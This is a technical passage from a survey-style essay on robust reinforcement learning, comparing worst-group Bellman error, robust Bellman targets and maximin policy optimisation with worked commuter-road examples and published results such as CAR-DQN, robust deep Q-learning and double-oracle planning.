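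The 2024 paper attributes ordinary agents' failure under attack, even if the ordinary optimal policy is robust, to their minimising an average error. An estimate can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in narrow spikes. The paper describes an environment in which such spikes can lie near almost every state. The agent plays well because it seldom lands on one, but an attacker can always push its observation onto one. Keeping the largest error small rules out tall spikes, and in this environment it shrinks the vulnerable states to a narrow band. Li and colleagues also prove that if the largest Bellman error is small, every estimate is close to its true value, which a small average Bellman error does not guarantee in general.

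The paper's method, CAR-DQN, approximates the largest error over every possible screen, since nobody can compute it exactly. For each recorded step, the algorithm searches for the altered screen whose estimate is furthest from the target. It then gives the steps with the largest errors more weight in the update. A softness setting controls how much more, ranging from counting only the worst step in the batch to counting all steps equally.

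The experiments tested CAR-DQN on four Atari games. The table shows scores in RoadRunner, the hardest of them, with and without an attack that uses ten gradient steps to find a damaging alteration.

| Training objective | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 43,795 | 0 |
| Average squared error | 30,620 | 0 |
| CAR-DQN, worst step only | 25,160 | 24,540 |
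| CAR-DQN, intermediate weighting | 49,500 | 48,230 |
| CAR-DQN, equal weights | 40,890 | 36,760 |

With equal weights, CAR-DQN scores 36,760 under attack, while both ordinary objectives score zero. Most of the protection therefore comes from searching over altered screens, and weighting the steps adds the rest. The weighting most resembles group DRO, and its extreme form, which uses only the worst step, had the lowest score without an attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to wasting the other samples in the batch. In the three easier games, using only the worst step came close to the best setting.

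Ordinary training was also fragile in the other games, with one partial exception. In Pong, the attack lowered the score of the agent trained on average absolute error from a perfect 21 to −21, the lowest possible, while CAR-DQN stayed at 21. The exception was Freeway, where training on squared error gave a mediocre score of about 22 with or without the attack.

CAR-DQN also compares well with earlier robust methods. When it and its predecessor SA-DQN used the same kind of search for alterations, CAR-DQN scored 43,286 under attack in RoadRunner and SA-DQN scored 20,482. When the methods instead computed limits on what any alteration could do, their scores differed little on the easier games. In BankHeist, for example, CAR-DQN scored 1,348 and another robust method, RADIAL-DQN, scored 1,342.

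These results are good evidence for minimising the largest Bellman error when one value function can be right under all conditions. They aren't evidence about groups whose rewards conflict, because the experiments contain no such groups.

### Small errors and wrong values

The bound requires a small error at every state and action. In practice, training reduces an average error over recorded steps, and Fujimoto and colleagues showed in 2022 how little this can reveal about the accuracy of the values. They studied a fixed policy in a single environment. Write Δ(s,a) for the value error, the estimate minus the true value. The Bellman error is then

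ε(s,a) = Δ(s,a) − γ E[ Δ(s′,a′) ]

Value errors at successive steps partly cancel in the Bellman error if they have the same sign. At γ = 0.99, estimates that are all 100 too high have a Bellman error of only 1. Estimates that are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low also have Bellman errors with an average size of 1, although they are 100 times more accurate. At this γ, if the average size of the Bellman error is 1, the average size of the value error can be anything from about 0.5 to 100.

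Cancellation hurts a greedy agent when the value errors differ between the actions it must choose from. In the two-loop example, the left loop's value was 100 too high and the right loop's was 100 too low. Within each loop the errors mostly cancelled, leaving a Bellman error of magnitude 1, even though the comparison between the loops was off by 200.

When data are missing, the Bellman error can be zero even though the value estimates are wrong. Suppose all rewards are zero, the discount factor is 0.99, and the dataset contains a single step, from state 1 to state 2. Estimates of 99 for state 1 and 100 for state 2 have no Bellman error on that step, since 99 = 0.99 × 100, but both true values are 0. Multiplying both estimates by a million would fit the data equally well. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the data lack a state-action pair that the policy would reach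 from the recorded ones. If there are several groups, one with many gaps in its data could have a low loss but badly wrong values, and the training algorithm would then shift weight to the others.

To find out whether these problems occur in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained value functions for expert policies in five simulated robot tasks. They compared three training methods:

- Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation to reduce the gap between them.
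- Fitted Q-evaluation adjusts only the current estimate and takes the next-state value from a copy that it refreshes from time to time.
- Monte Carlo estimation fits the estimates to the returns that actually followed.

The first experiment used a million steps recorded from the expert policy. Residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error, followed by fitted Q-evaluation and then Monte Carlo estimation, but it usually had the highest value error. The second experiment used data with more gaps, recorded from noisier versions of the expert, and compared the two methods based on the Bellman equation, residual minimisation and fitted Q-evaluation. The next table gives its results for a simulated humanoid, with value error as a fraction of the average true value.

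| Source of the data | Squared Bellman error, residual minimisation | Value error, residual minimisation | Squared Bellman error, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error, fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Expert with noise level 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| Expert with noise level 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

A little noise in the data halved the Bellman error of residual minimisation but increased its value error more than tenfold. Fitted Q-evaluation had a far larger Bellman error but much more accurate values, and it was more accurate on every noisy dataset in all five tasks. Randomness in the environment cannot explain the gap, because the simulator and the expert policy were both deterministic.

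The paper's conclusion is narrower than the claim in its title that the Bellman error is a poor replacement for value error. With data from the policy under evaluation, the two errors are strongly correlated among value functions trained by the same method, so the Bellman error is still a usable objective in that setting. It is a poor way to compare value functions trained by different methods, and a poor objective when the data come from another policy.

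The group objective that Liu and colleagues rejected takes its next-state values from a refreshed copy of the network, which makes it closer to fitted Q-evaluation than to residual minimisation. Its estimates should therefore be less prone to adjusting to match each other. The groups still conflict, because after every refresh the network has to fit one estimate to several different rewards.

### Errors in the states that matter

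Accurate values are only a means to a good policy, so the return of the resulting policies is a fairer test of the Bellman error. Geist and colleagues had run such a test several years earlier. They generated 100 random decision processes, each with 30 states, four actions and a reward in one state out of ten. One method searched for the policy with the highest expected return, and the other searched the same family of policies for the smallest residual, defined as the average gain from replacing the policy's first action with the best one. The researchers knew every process exactly and could compute exact gradients, so noise affected neither method.

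When both methods trained on all states equally, minimising the residual improved the policies, but less effectively than maximising the return directly. Maximising the return often found better policies while the residual went up.

The gap depended on which states the methods trained on. In a further experiment, Geist and colleagues counted only the return from one starting state and varied how closely the training states matched those the optimal policy visits. They measured the mismatch by the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state and how often that state appears in training. At a ratio of 1, a perfect match, the methods did equally well. As the ratio rose towards 25, direct maximisation was unaffected, but residual minimisation got worse until it barely improved on its initial policy.

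Their theory supports the same conclusion. The loss of return is at most the average residual times the mismatch ratio, divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 and a ratio of 25, the bound is 2,500 times the average residual. A designer can rarely choose data that match the optimal policy well, because that requires knowing which states the policy visits. This is even harder with several groups, because their optimal policies may visit different states, and a dataset that suits one group may suit the others badly.

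Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain why theorists moved from the largest error to averages of this kind. When there are too many states to visit, training data can only show that the error is small on average over the data. For a fixed policy, the error in its estimated return is at most

√C / (1 − γ) × (root-mean-square Bellman error on the data)

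where C is the largest ratio between the policy's visits to a state and action and their share of the data. If a policy spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.2% of the data, C is at least 100 and its square root at least 10. At γ = 0.99 the whole factor is then at least 1,000. C can be much smaller if the value function is a simple combination of features, because the data then have to cover only the features and not every state. The worst-group Bellman error is also an average over data. Even when the groups agree on the best action, a low value is reassuring only if each group's data cover the states that good policies reach in that group.

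Jiang and Xie also describe a problem with random transitions. In the road example with noisy travel times, the variance that entered the loss was constant within each group. Over several steps, the variance depends on Q itself, so an algorithm can lower the loss by giving all possible next states similar values, even if their true values differ. As a remedy, Baird proposed in 1995 drawing two independent next states from the same state and action, which is possible only with a simulator.

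The correction that Antos and colleagues published in 2008 works on recorded data. It fits a second function to the same targets and subtracts that function's loss as an estimate of the variance. The second function must be flexible enough to represent the correct target for every candidate Q. In supervised learning, a designer who doubts such a condition can use a larger model. But if the same family of functions supplies both Q and the correction, enlarging it can make the condition harder to meet, because every added candidate brings a new target that the family must represent.

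### The current defence

The criticisms have become standard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents cancellation and missing data as the two known ways that values can be inaccurate despite a low Bellman error. Researchers still work on minimising the error, and Lee and Yang made the most thorough recent case for doing so in January 2026. They concede that the method is often less efficient than dynamic programming and harder to use when the agent must learn from experience, but argue that it converges more reliably.

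The maximum over next actions in the target makes the objective non-smooth and non-convex, so an algorithm could in principle get stuck far from the solution. Lee and Yang prove that this cannot happen when a table holds a separate value for every state and action. The only stationary point is then the optimal value function, and a suitable form of gradient descent converges to it. Value iteration, the standard dynamic programming method, converges faster. If a smooth approximation replaces the maximum, ordinary gradient descent also converges at an exponential rate, but to the solution of the smoothed problem.

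The advantage appears when the value function is a weighted sum of features. Value iteration may then fail to converge, while gradient descent on the smoothed Bellman error still approaches points where the gradient is zero. Lee and Yang give an example in which value iteration becomes unstable and their method finds a usable policy. But a point with zero gradient may not be the global minimum, and even the global minimum is close to the true values only if the features can represent them well.

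Lee and Yang also prove a version of the bound on the greedy policy's loss that uses the square root of the summed squared errors, which is never smaller than the largest error. This connects the usual squared loss to the quality of the policy for a small table, but the connection is weak for a large one. With a million entries, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 allows a single error as large as 10.

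*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (October 2026) measures Bellman error over a language model's whole response instead of step by step. It applies an earlier method by Yuan and colleagues to models that solve arithmetic problems. Measuring the error over the whole response avoids the need for two independent next states, and training requires only one response per prompt and no separate value network.

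Both lines of work make it easier to minimise the Bellman error under a single set of rewards, but neither lowers the floor of D/2, which depends only on how much the groups' rewards differ.

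## The case for putting the worst case inside the training target

The floor of D/2 exists because a single estimate has to match a different target in every group. A designer can remove it by settling on one target before measuring any error. Write y(s,a,g) for the target in group g, which is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

y(s,a,g) = R(s,a,g) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

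Minimising the worst-group Bellman error means squaring the errors and then finding the worst group:

max over g of the average of ( Q(s,a) − y(s,a,g) )²

The alternative finds the lowest target for each state and action, and then squares the error:

average of ( Q(s,a) − min over g of y(s,a,g) )²

For the three roads, the lowest targets are 0 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C. A table of values can match all three exactly, and the greedy policy then takes road B, which saves 4 minutes whichever road the city digs up. The earlier estimate for road A was 5 minutes, which it saves in neither group. The new estimate is 0, the least it saves in either group. Good conditions no longer raise the estimate, so road A's target would still be 0 if it saved 20 minutes in group 1.

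The change also corrects the choice in two other versions of the example:

| Version | Values that minimise the largest error | Greedy choice and its lowest reward | Lowest targets | Greedy choice and its lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original roads A, B, C | 5, 4, 4.5 | A, 0 | 0, 4, 0 | B, 4 |
| Storm in group 2 | −45, −46, −45.5 | A, −100 | −100, −96, −91 | C, −91 |
| Two roads, uneven records | 2.8, 7.2 | B, 0 | 2, 0 | A, 2 |

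In the last row, the uneven records no longer matter, because each road has only one target.

The minimum has to be over expected rewards, not the rewards of single trips. Suppose the savings in group 2 are normally distributed, again with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, and the commuter uses the lower of one trip from each group as his target. Road B's target then averages about 0.8 instead of 4, because an unusually bad trip in group 2 lowers the minimum but an unusually good one can't raise it. A designer therefore needs an estimate of every action's expected reward in every group. Group DRO needs less, since it can train on whatever steps each group's data contain.

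### The robust Bellman operator

Over several steps, each target contains estimates that training is still changing, so it isn't obvious that the process settles down. The robust Bellman operator, written T, is the rule that replaces every value in a table with its robust target. If the groups differ only in their rewards, it is

(TQ)(s,a) = min over g of R(s,a,g) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

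The minimum doesn't depend on Q, so the problem is an ordinary MDP with every reward at its lowest value, and any standard algorithm can solve it.

Most published work instead treats the rewards as known and the transitions as uncertain. With P(s,a) as the set of possible distributions of the next state, the operator becomes

(TQ)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ min over p in P(s,a) of E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

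where p supplies the next state. The worst distribution now depends on which states have low values, so an algorithm has to find it again whenever Q changes.

Both operators are contractions, meaning that they bring any two tables of values closer together. If two tables differ by at most c in every entry, their highest values in each state also differ by at most c, and their discounted expectations by at most γc. If every candidate for a minimum changes by at most γc, so does the minimum. Applying T once therefore shrinks the largest difference between the tables by at least a factor of γ. Two different tables cannot both stay unchanged, so T has only one fixed point, and applying T repeatedly approaches it from any starting table. At γ = 0.9, 44 applications remove more than 99% of the initial distance.

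The greedy policy at the fixed point has the best guarantee against an opponent who picks a group at every step, after seeing the state and the action. Let V(s) be the highest action value in state s. The greedy action's value is the lowest of its targets, so V(s) is at most the expected reward plus γ E[ V(s′) ] in every group. Applying this bound at each later step shows that the greedy policy's expected return is at least V(s), whatever the opponent does. No policy can guarantee more, because no action's lowest target exceeds V(s), and an opponent who always picks the group with the lowest target therefore limits every policy's expected return to at most V(s).

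Rectangular uncertainty gives the opponent exactly this freedom. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) ask whether memory changes the result when the transitions are uncertain. They let the policy and the opponent each use the full history, only the current state and time, or only the current state. The best guaranteed return is the same in all nine combinations, and the robust Bellman equation gives it.

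### A bound without a floor

The proof that a small Bellman error implies a nearly optimal policy carries over to the robust target. If every estimate is within ε of its robust target, the greedy policy's guaranteed return, against the rectangular opponent, is within

2ε / (1 − γ)

of the best. The formula is the same as before, but ε can now be zero however much the groups' rewards differ.

Putting the worst case inside the training target removes the conflict between groups, but a low Bellman error is still not a reliable sign of accurate values. Like the ordinary Bellman error, the robust version compares one estimate with another, so errors can cancel or go undetected where data is missing.

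### An early method with a misleading name

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues at DeepMind tested a robust target in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. Despite its name, their "worst-case squared TD error" takes the worst case inside the square, so their 2019 results are early evidence for the robust target, not for the method that Liu and colleagues rejected.

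The method changes the critic's training target in an actor-critic algorithm. The critic is a network that estimates action values, and the actor is a policy network that shifts towards actions with higher estimates. The robust algorithm uses three versions of a simulated task, which might differ in the length of a pole that the agent must balance. The agent acts in only one of them, but at each update the simulator computes the next state under all three, and the critic's target uses the lowest of the three next-state values.

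Mankowitz and colleagues trained agents on nine control tasks and tested them on three versions of each task that no agent had seen. The robust agents did better than the ordinary ones on all nine tasks. On the two tasks where they tried training the ordinary agent for three times as many episodes, it still didn't match the robust one, and the extra training sometimes made it perform worse.

A comparison with domain randomisation comes closer to testing the choice between the two losses. In domain randomisation, agents act in all three versions and training averages their TD errors, so the variety enters through the loss. The robust agent did much better on both tasks, but so did a "soft-robust" agent, whose target uses the average of the three next-state values instead of the lowest. Taking the minimum therefore cannot explain the whole advantage over domain randomisation. The experiments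 support the robust target but do not test it directly against group DRO, because none of the agents minimised the largest squared error.

Taking the minimum helped in its own right. The soft-robust agent never outperformed the fully robust one in the main tests, and the soft-robust agent's performance fell as the test versions moved further from the training version. The choice of training versions also mattered, because a minimum over three versions protects against conditions that resemble one of them. When the test pendulums were 1.5 to 1.7 metres long, the robust agent did better if the longest training pendulum was closer to those lengths.

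### Computing the minimum without a list

Three simulators are easy to compare, but a designer may want protection against every distribution close to an estimated one, and there are infinitely many of these. For some sets the minimum has a simple formula. Wang and Zou, in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021), suppose that an opponent takes over the transition with probability ρ and can then send the agent to any state. The opponent will choose the state with the lowest value, so the robust target for an observed step is

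r + γ [ (1 − ρ) V(s′) + ρ × (lowest V in any state) ]

If the observed next state is worth −35, the worst state is worth −100 and ρ is 0.1, the bracket equals −41.5. The algorithm needs only ordinary recorded steps, and Wang and Zou prove that it converges to the optimal robust values with the same amount of data as ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant factor. The opponent is crude, though, because it can move a commuter from his office to the city's worst traffic jam in one step.

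A more realistic opponent has to pay for distance. Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, allow any next-state distribution within a distance d of a reference distribution. Their starting point is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Write f(y) for the reward plus discounted value if the next state is y, and X for a next state drawn from the reference distribution. The lowest expected value of f within distance d is then

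max over λ ≥ 0 of { E[ min over y of ( f(y) + λ |X − y| ) ] − λd }

This is the dual form of the problem, which replaces a search over distributions with a search over one number, the penalty λ per unit of distance. The opponent moves each outcome X to a worse outcome y only if the loss in value exceeds λ times the distance between them.

Suppose y is the commuter's delay and each minute of delay lowers the value by 1. If λ is below 1, the opponent would lengthen the delay without limit. If λ is 1 or more, the opponent gains nothing by lengthening it, and the expression equals minus the average delay, minus λd. The expression is therefore largest at λ = 1, and an opponent with an average budget of 5 minutes lowers the target by 5.

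Finding the worst y exactly is usually impractical when there are infinitely many states. Lu and colleagues use the Sinkhorn distance, which adds a smoothing term to the Wasserstein distance. This turns the inner minimum into a soft minimum, an average that gives far more weight to low values, which an algorithm can estimate from sampled candidate states. For each recorded step, their robust deep Q-network draws these candidates, searches for the best λ and trains the network to minimize its squared distance from the resulting target. This method needs a reward function that it can evaluate at every candidate, while an ordinary deep Q-network uses only the rewards it has observed. Because the reward may depend on the next state, uncertainty about transitions can also make the reward uncertain.

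The procedure biases the targets upward. The exact formula uses one λ for all possible next states, but the algorithm has only one next state per recorded step and chooses a separate λ for each step. In effect, the opponent must use the same budget on every outcome and cannot concentrate it where it would do the most harm. Collecting more steps doesn't generally remove the bias. In a trading experiment, Lu and colleagues estimated that the bias was small compared with the robust penalty.

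They prove two results that connect the training error to the policy. If the states are bounded and the network's robust Bellman error is below ε everywhere, every estimate is within ε/(1 − γ) of the optimal robust value. And if every estimate is within e of that value, and the policy always takes an action whose estimate is within ξ of the highest, its worst-case return is within

(2e + ξ) / (1 − γ)

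of the best. The term ξ is useful when actions are continuous and an agent can only find the best one approximately. As with Singh and Yee's bound, chaining the two results gives a weaker guarantee than the direct bound. Lu and colleagues also show that a suitable network exists. They don't prove that their training procedure finds it.

### Tests of the robust Q-network

In the simplest test, the agent sees a number between 0 and 1 and can bet that the next number will be higher, bet that it will be lower, or not bet. It trains on a distribution estimated from only five samples and then plays under the true one. Lu and colleagues repeated this 100 times with fresh samples and varied how heavily losses counted. The table shows the average reward per step and the level that all but the worst 5% of the repetitions exceeded.

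| Multiplier on losses | Ordinary network, average | Ordinary network, worst 5% | Robust network, average | Robust network, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.076 | 0.091 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.032 | −0.110 | 0.047 | 0.015 |
| 10 | −0.009 | −0.257 | 0.031 | 0.009 |

When losses and gains counted equally, robustness only lowered reward, but when mistakes were heavily penalized, the robust network did better both on average and in the bad cases. Doubling the distance d in the middle row removed every negative result but lowered the average to 0.027, below that of the ordinary network.

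In the trading tests, agents trained on a simulator of the S&P 500 share index and then traded on the index's actual movements from 2021 to 2025. In the simulator, the ordinary agent earned an annual log return of 0.231, more than twice the return from holding the index. On the real index it earned 0.079, while holding the index earned 0.123. The robust agents earned no more than the ordinary agent, between 0.062 and 0.079, but their largest fall from a peak was smaller, between 10.8% and 15.0% compared with 17.7%. The real market grew faster than the simulated one, and the robust agents could not benefit from this because they were trained to prepare for worse conditions.

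A test with five US stocks shows how much returns can depend on d. On real prices from July 2021 to June 2026, the ordinary agent earned 0.066 a year. Robust agents with small values of d earned 0.051 and 0.061, and those with large values earned 0.113 to 0.124. In the simulator the order was reversed, and agents with small values earned about 0.23 while those with large values earned 0.098 to 0.113. A designer who chose d by simulator results would have picked one of the worst settings on real prices. Even the best robust agent earned less than an equal investment in all five stocks, rebalanced daily, which returned 0.146.

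### Worst-case critics in the policy update

An agent can also learn a worst-case critic alongside an ordinary one and use both to update its policy. WocaR-RL (Liang et al., 2022) does this for attacks on the agent's observations. Its worst-case critic estimates the return after an action if an attacker distorts the observations, and the policy update favours actions with a high estimate.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show why this may not be enough. They bound the return that a policy π loses under attack:

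loss ≤ c E[ D(s) ] − E[ A(s,a) ] / (1 − γ)

Here A(s,a) is the worst-case advantage, the amount by which an action's worst-case value exceeds the state's. D(s) measures how much the attacker can change the policy's action probabilities in state s. The constant c is 4/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward, so at γ = 0.99 it is 40,000 times that reward. WocaR-RL acts on the advantage rather than D(s). An older method penalises D(s), which keeps the policy's behaviour similar when the observation changes slightly.

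Andam and colleagues tested these methods on three simulated walking robots, with 2,328 trained attackers for each method and robot. The table shows the lowest return across three types of attack.

| Robot | Worst-case critic alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −88.8 | 3,795.7 | 4,396.7 |
| Hopper | 595.9 | 1,128.5 | 1,150.7 |
| Walker2d | 184.9 | 400.9 | 4,444.1 |

The agent with only the worst-case critic scored 5,666 on HalfCheetah without an attack, so it had learned the task well but was still easy to defeat. On Walker2d, the agent was protected only when both parts were used together. Andam and colleagues also tried adjusting the weight of the robustness terms during training. This scored higher than the worst-case critic alone on every robot, but it reached only 1,603 on Walker2d, far below the combination with a fixed weight.

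The failure of the critic alone is partly specific to attacks on observations. Knowing the best action is of little use if a small distortion of the observation makes the agent choose another. When only the rewards differ between groups, the agent still takes the action it decides on, as the commuter does with road B.

### The cost of an opponent who sees the action

With a fixed list of groups, the rectangular opponent's options include everything that can really happen, so the robust target's greedy policy earns at least its fixed-point value in every group. But another policy may be able to guarantee more. For example, road B guarantees 4 minutes, while the best mixture of A and C guarantees an average of 4.74.

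The robust target misses this mixture because it gives both A and C a value of 0. Road A fails to save time only in group 2, and road C only in group 1, so the two zeros never occur together. An opponent who saw the commuter's choice before digging up a road could make either road save nothing, and randomising would not help. The mixture's advantage can be much larger than in this example. If A and C each saved 100 minutes in their good group, an even mixture would guarantee an average of 50, but the robust target would still lead to road B, which saves 4.

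Wang, Si and colleagues illustrate the problem with a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. If the opponent sees the order, it can make demand low after a large order and high after a small one. Real customers don't respond to the shop's order in this way. A weaker opponent chooses the demand for each stock level without seeing the order. The equivalent for groups of rewards is an opponent who picks a group in each state before the policy draws its action:

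V(s) = max over π of min over g of E[ R(s,a,g) + γ V(s′) ]

Here π stands for the probabilities of the actions in state s, and the expectation is over the action and the next state. This equation also has a single solution, and for the three roads it gives 4.74. The agent can no longer use the simple greedy rule, because the best policy may have to randomise. It must instead solve a small game in every state to find the action probabilities. The opponent can still change groups from one step to the next, which makes it too strong if the group is fixed for a whole episode.

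## The case for optimising a policy's worst-case return directly

The robust target misses the mixture of roads A and C because it takes each road's lowest reward before comparing policies. A designer can instead keep each group's rewards together, calculate each policy's return in every group, and look for the policy whose lowest return is highest. If the transitions are known and only the rewards differ between groups, a computer can solve this problem exactly.

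### A linear program for the maximin policy

Write n(s,a) for the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. The policy's return in group g is then

J(π,g) = sum over s and a of n(s,a) R(s,a,g)

An agent can only act in a state as often as it arrives there, so the visits to every state s must satisfy

sum over a of n(s,a) = P(start in s) + γ × sum over s′ and a′ of P(s | s′,a′) n(s′,a′)

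Any non-negative numbers n(s,a) that meet this condition are the visits of some policy. That policy takes action a in state s with probability n(s,a) divided by the total for s. The designer can therefore search over visits instead of policies, which is much easier because the returns and the conditions are all linear in the visits.

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, used this fact to plan a robot's path past sensors that an opponent has hidden. Each possible placement of the sensors gives the robot a different set of costs, so each placement is a group. With rewards in place of costs, their linear program is

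maximise t, subject to t ≤ sum over s and a of n(s,a) R(s,a,g) for every group g

where n must also be non-negative and meet the condition on visits. The largest possible t is the maximin value. For the three roads, the visits are just the probabilities of taking each road, and the two constraints are t ≤ 10n(A) + 4n(B) and t ≤ 4n(B) + 9n(C). The solution is n = (9/19, 0, 10/19) and t = 90/19, the mixture that guarantees an average of 4.74 minutes.

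Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual is the opponent's problem of choosing the weights q(g):

minimise V(start), subject to V(s) ≥ sum over g of q(g) R(s,a,g) + γ E[ V(s′) ] for every s and a

For fixed weights, the smallest V that meets these constraints is the ordinary optimal value function for the blended rewards. The opponent therefore looks for the blend whose optimal policy has the lowest return.

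### Why the value function is not enough

McMahan and colleagues warn against acting greedily on the value function that the dual produces. The greedy policy is a best response to the opponent's weights, but the two together are not generally an equilibrium. In the three-roads example, A and C tie at the opponent's weights, and neither is safe alone.

The actions in the maximin mixture must always tie against the opponent's weights, because if one earned less than another, the policy could earn more by dropping it. In *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability* (2006), McMahan concludes that the problem needs a different representation of policies, because a value function can represent a deterministic greedy policy but not an arbitrary randomised one. The visits n provide that representation.

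### Solving it with an ordinary planner

Solving a large linear program is slow compared with running an ordinary planning algorithm. McMahan and colleagues therefore built two methods around an "oracle", a routine that returns the best policy for one fixed set of rewards.

The single-oracle algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round, the oracle finds the best policy against the current weights and adds it to the list. A small linear program then finds the weights that are worst for a designer who can only mix policies on the list. The algorithm stops when the oracle returns a policy that the list already contains. For the three roads, starting from equal weights, it needs three rounds:

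| Round | Weight on group 1 | Best road and its average reward | List after the round | Best guarantee from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | A, 5 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | C, 9 | A, C | 4.74 |
| 3 | 9/19 | A or C, 4.74 | A, C | 4.74 |

The third column gives an upper limit on the highest return a policy can guarantee, because no policy's worst-case return exceeds its average return over a blend. The last column gives a lower limit. The gap between the two tells a designer who stops early how far, at most, the current mixture is from the best one.

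The loop resembles group DRO, which also moves weight towards groups that do badly and then trains again. But here the weights depend on returns instead of prediction errors, and the result is a mixture of the policies on the list. Taking only the last policy would bring back the problem with ties.

The double-oracle algorithm is designed for problems with many groups. For example, an opponent placing two sensors among 100 locations has 4,950 possible placements. The algorithm keeps a short list of policies for one side and a short list of groups for the other, and solves the game restricted to those lists. Each side then adds its best reply to the other's current mixture, and the algorithm stops when neither side has anything new to add. Many policies and groups are never added to the lists.

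McMahan and colleagues timed this method on a map of a university hall, which they had prepared for robot laser tag and divided into grids of different sizes.

| Grid | Sensor placements | Linear program, seconds | Double oracle, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 | 1.9 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 | 8.4 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 | 10.5 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 | 18.3 |

The largest gaps in speed arose partly because the linear-programming software ran short of memory. Even without that problem, the double-oracle method was at least ten times faster in most cases. The robot's best plan was a random choice among several paths, which shows that randomising can be necessary in larger problems too.

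### What the agent may observe

These methods assume that the agent does not learn about the group from the rewards it receives. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows how much this can matter with an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. In one group, the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, and in the other group the rewards are reversed. If the agent cannot observe its rewards, it can do no better than choose each action with equal probability at every step, which guarantees an expected return of 5 when γ = 0.9. If it sees its first reward, it knows the group and can guarantee 9.5.

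The advantage disappears if the opponent can also choose the average of the two reward functions. Both actions then give a reward of ½ at every step, so the rewards contain no information about which action is better, and the guarantee returns to 5. When observation does help, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP in which the group is a hidden part of the state, and such problems are much harder to solve. McMahan and colleagues accepted the restriction because it made a fast algorithm possible.

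### Fixed groups and changing groups

Even without randomisation, optimising the return of a whole policy gives a different answer from the robust target. Suppose the commuter chooses between two routes, each with two legs, and there is no discounting. The table shows the minutes saved on each leg.

| | Group 1, first leg | Group 1, second leg | Group 2, first leg | Group 2, second leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
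| Route X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Route Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Route X saves 10 minutes in either group and route Y saves 8, so the maximin policy takes X. The robust target uses the lowest reward on each leg, so it scores X at 0 + 0 = 0 and Y at 4 + 4 = 8, and selects Y. The zero for X combines the first leg of group 2 with the second leg of group 1, which cannot happen if the group stays fixed for the whole trip. An opponent who must choose a group in each state before seeing the action could still combine these legs, so the game-in-every-state equation also selects Y.

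However, if the city can move its roadworks while the commuter is driving, the combination can occur and Y is the right choice. The designer has to know how the groups behave. A robot will probably have the same worn motor for the whole episode, but traffic can change between junctions.

Random changes of group don't by themselves justify assuming the worst case at every step. McMahan and colleagues point out that drawing the group once from fixed weights gives the same expected result as redrawing it from those weights at every step. With weight q on group 1, X saves an average of 10q on the first leg and 10(1 − q) on the second, for a total of 10 whatever q is. X becomes risky only if the weights can change between the legs, with more weight on group 2 in the first and more on group 1 in the second.

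### Rewards whose errors share a budget

In *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) study the same conflict when the possible rewards form a continuous set instead of a short list. The transitions are known, and the designer has an estimated reward function, R₀. The true rewards may differ from R₀, but the combined error across all states and actions must stay within a budget α. An opponent choosing these errors who uses much of the budget in one state has less left for the others.

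The usual robust recursion does not account for this limit. Gadot and colleagues prove that it finds the correct values for a different problem, in which the uncertainty set is the smallest one that contains the real set and lets each state vary independently. This set can be far larger than the real one. For example, if two groups have different rewards in each of 20 states, choosing a group separately in each state produces 2²⁰ (more than a million) reward functions, of which only two can occur.

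The worst case within a shared budget has a simple formula. Suppose that the sum of the squared errors can be at most α². The opponent lowers the policy's return by the sum of each error times the number of visits it affects. The reduction is largest when the errors are proportional to the visits, so

worst-case return = return under R₀ − α × √( sum over s and a of n(s,a)² )

The penalty is largest when the policy concentrates its visits on a few actions. For example, suppose an agent chooses once between actions with estimated rewards of 5 and 4, and α is 3. Always taking the first action guarantees 5 − 3 = 2. Choosing each with equal probability guarantees 4.5 − 3 × 0.707, or about 2.38, although the average estimated reward is lower. Other ways of measuring the budget lead to other penalties. If the budget only limits each error to at most α, every reward falls by α and the best policy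 does not change. If the absolute errors must add up to at most α, the opponent can use the entire budget on the most visited action.

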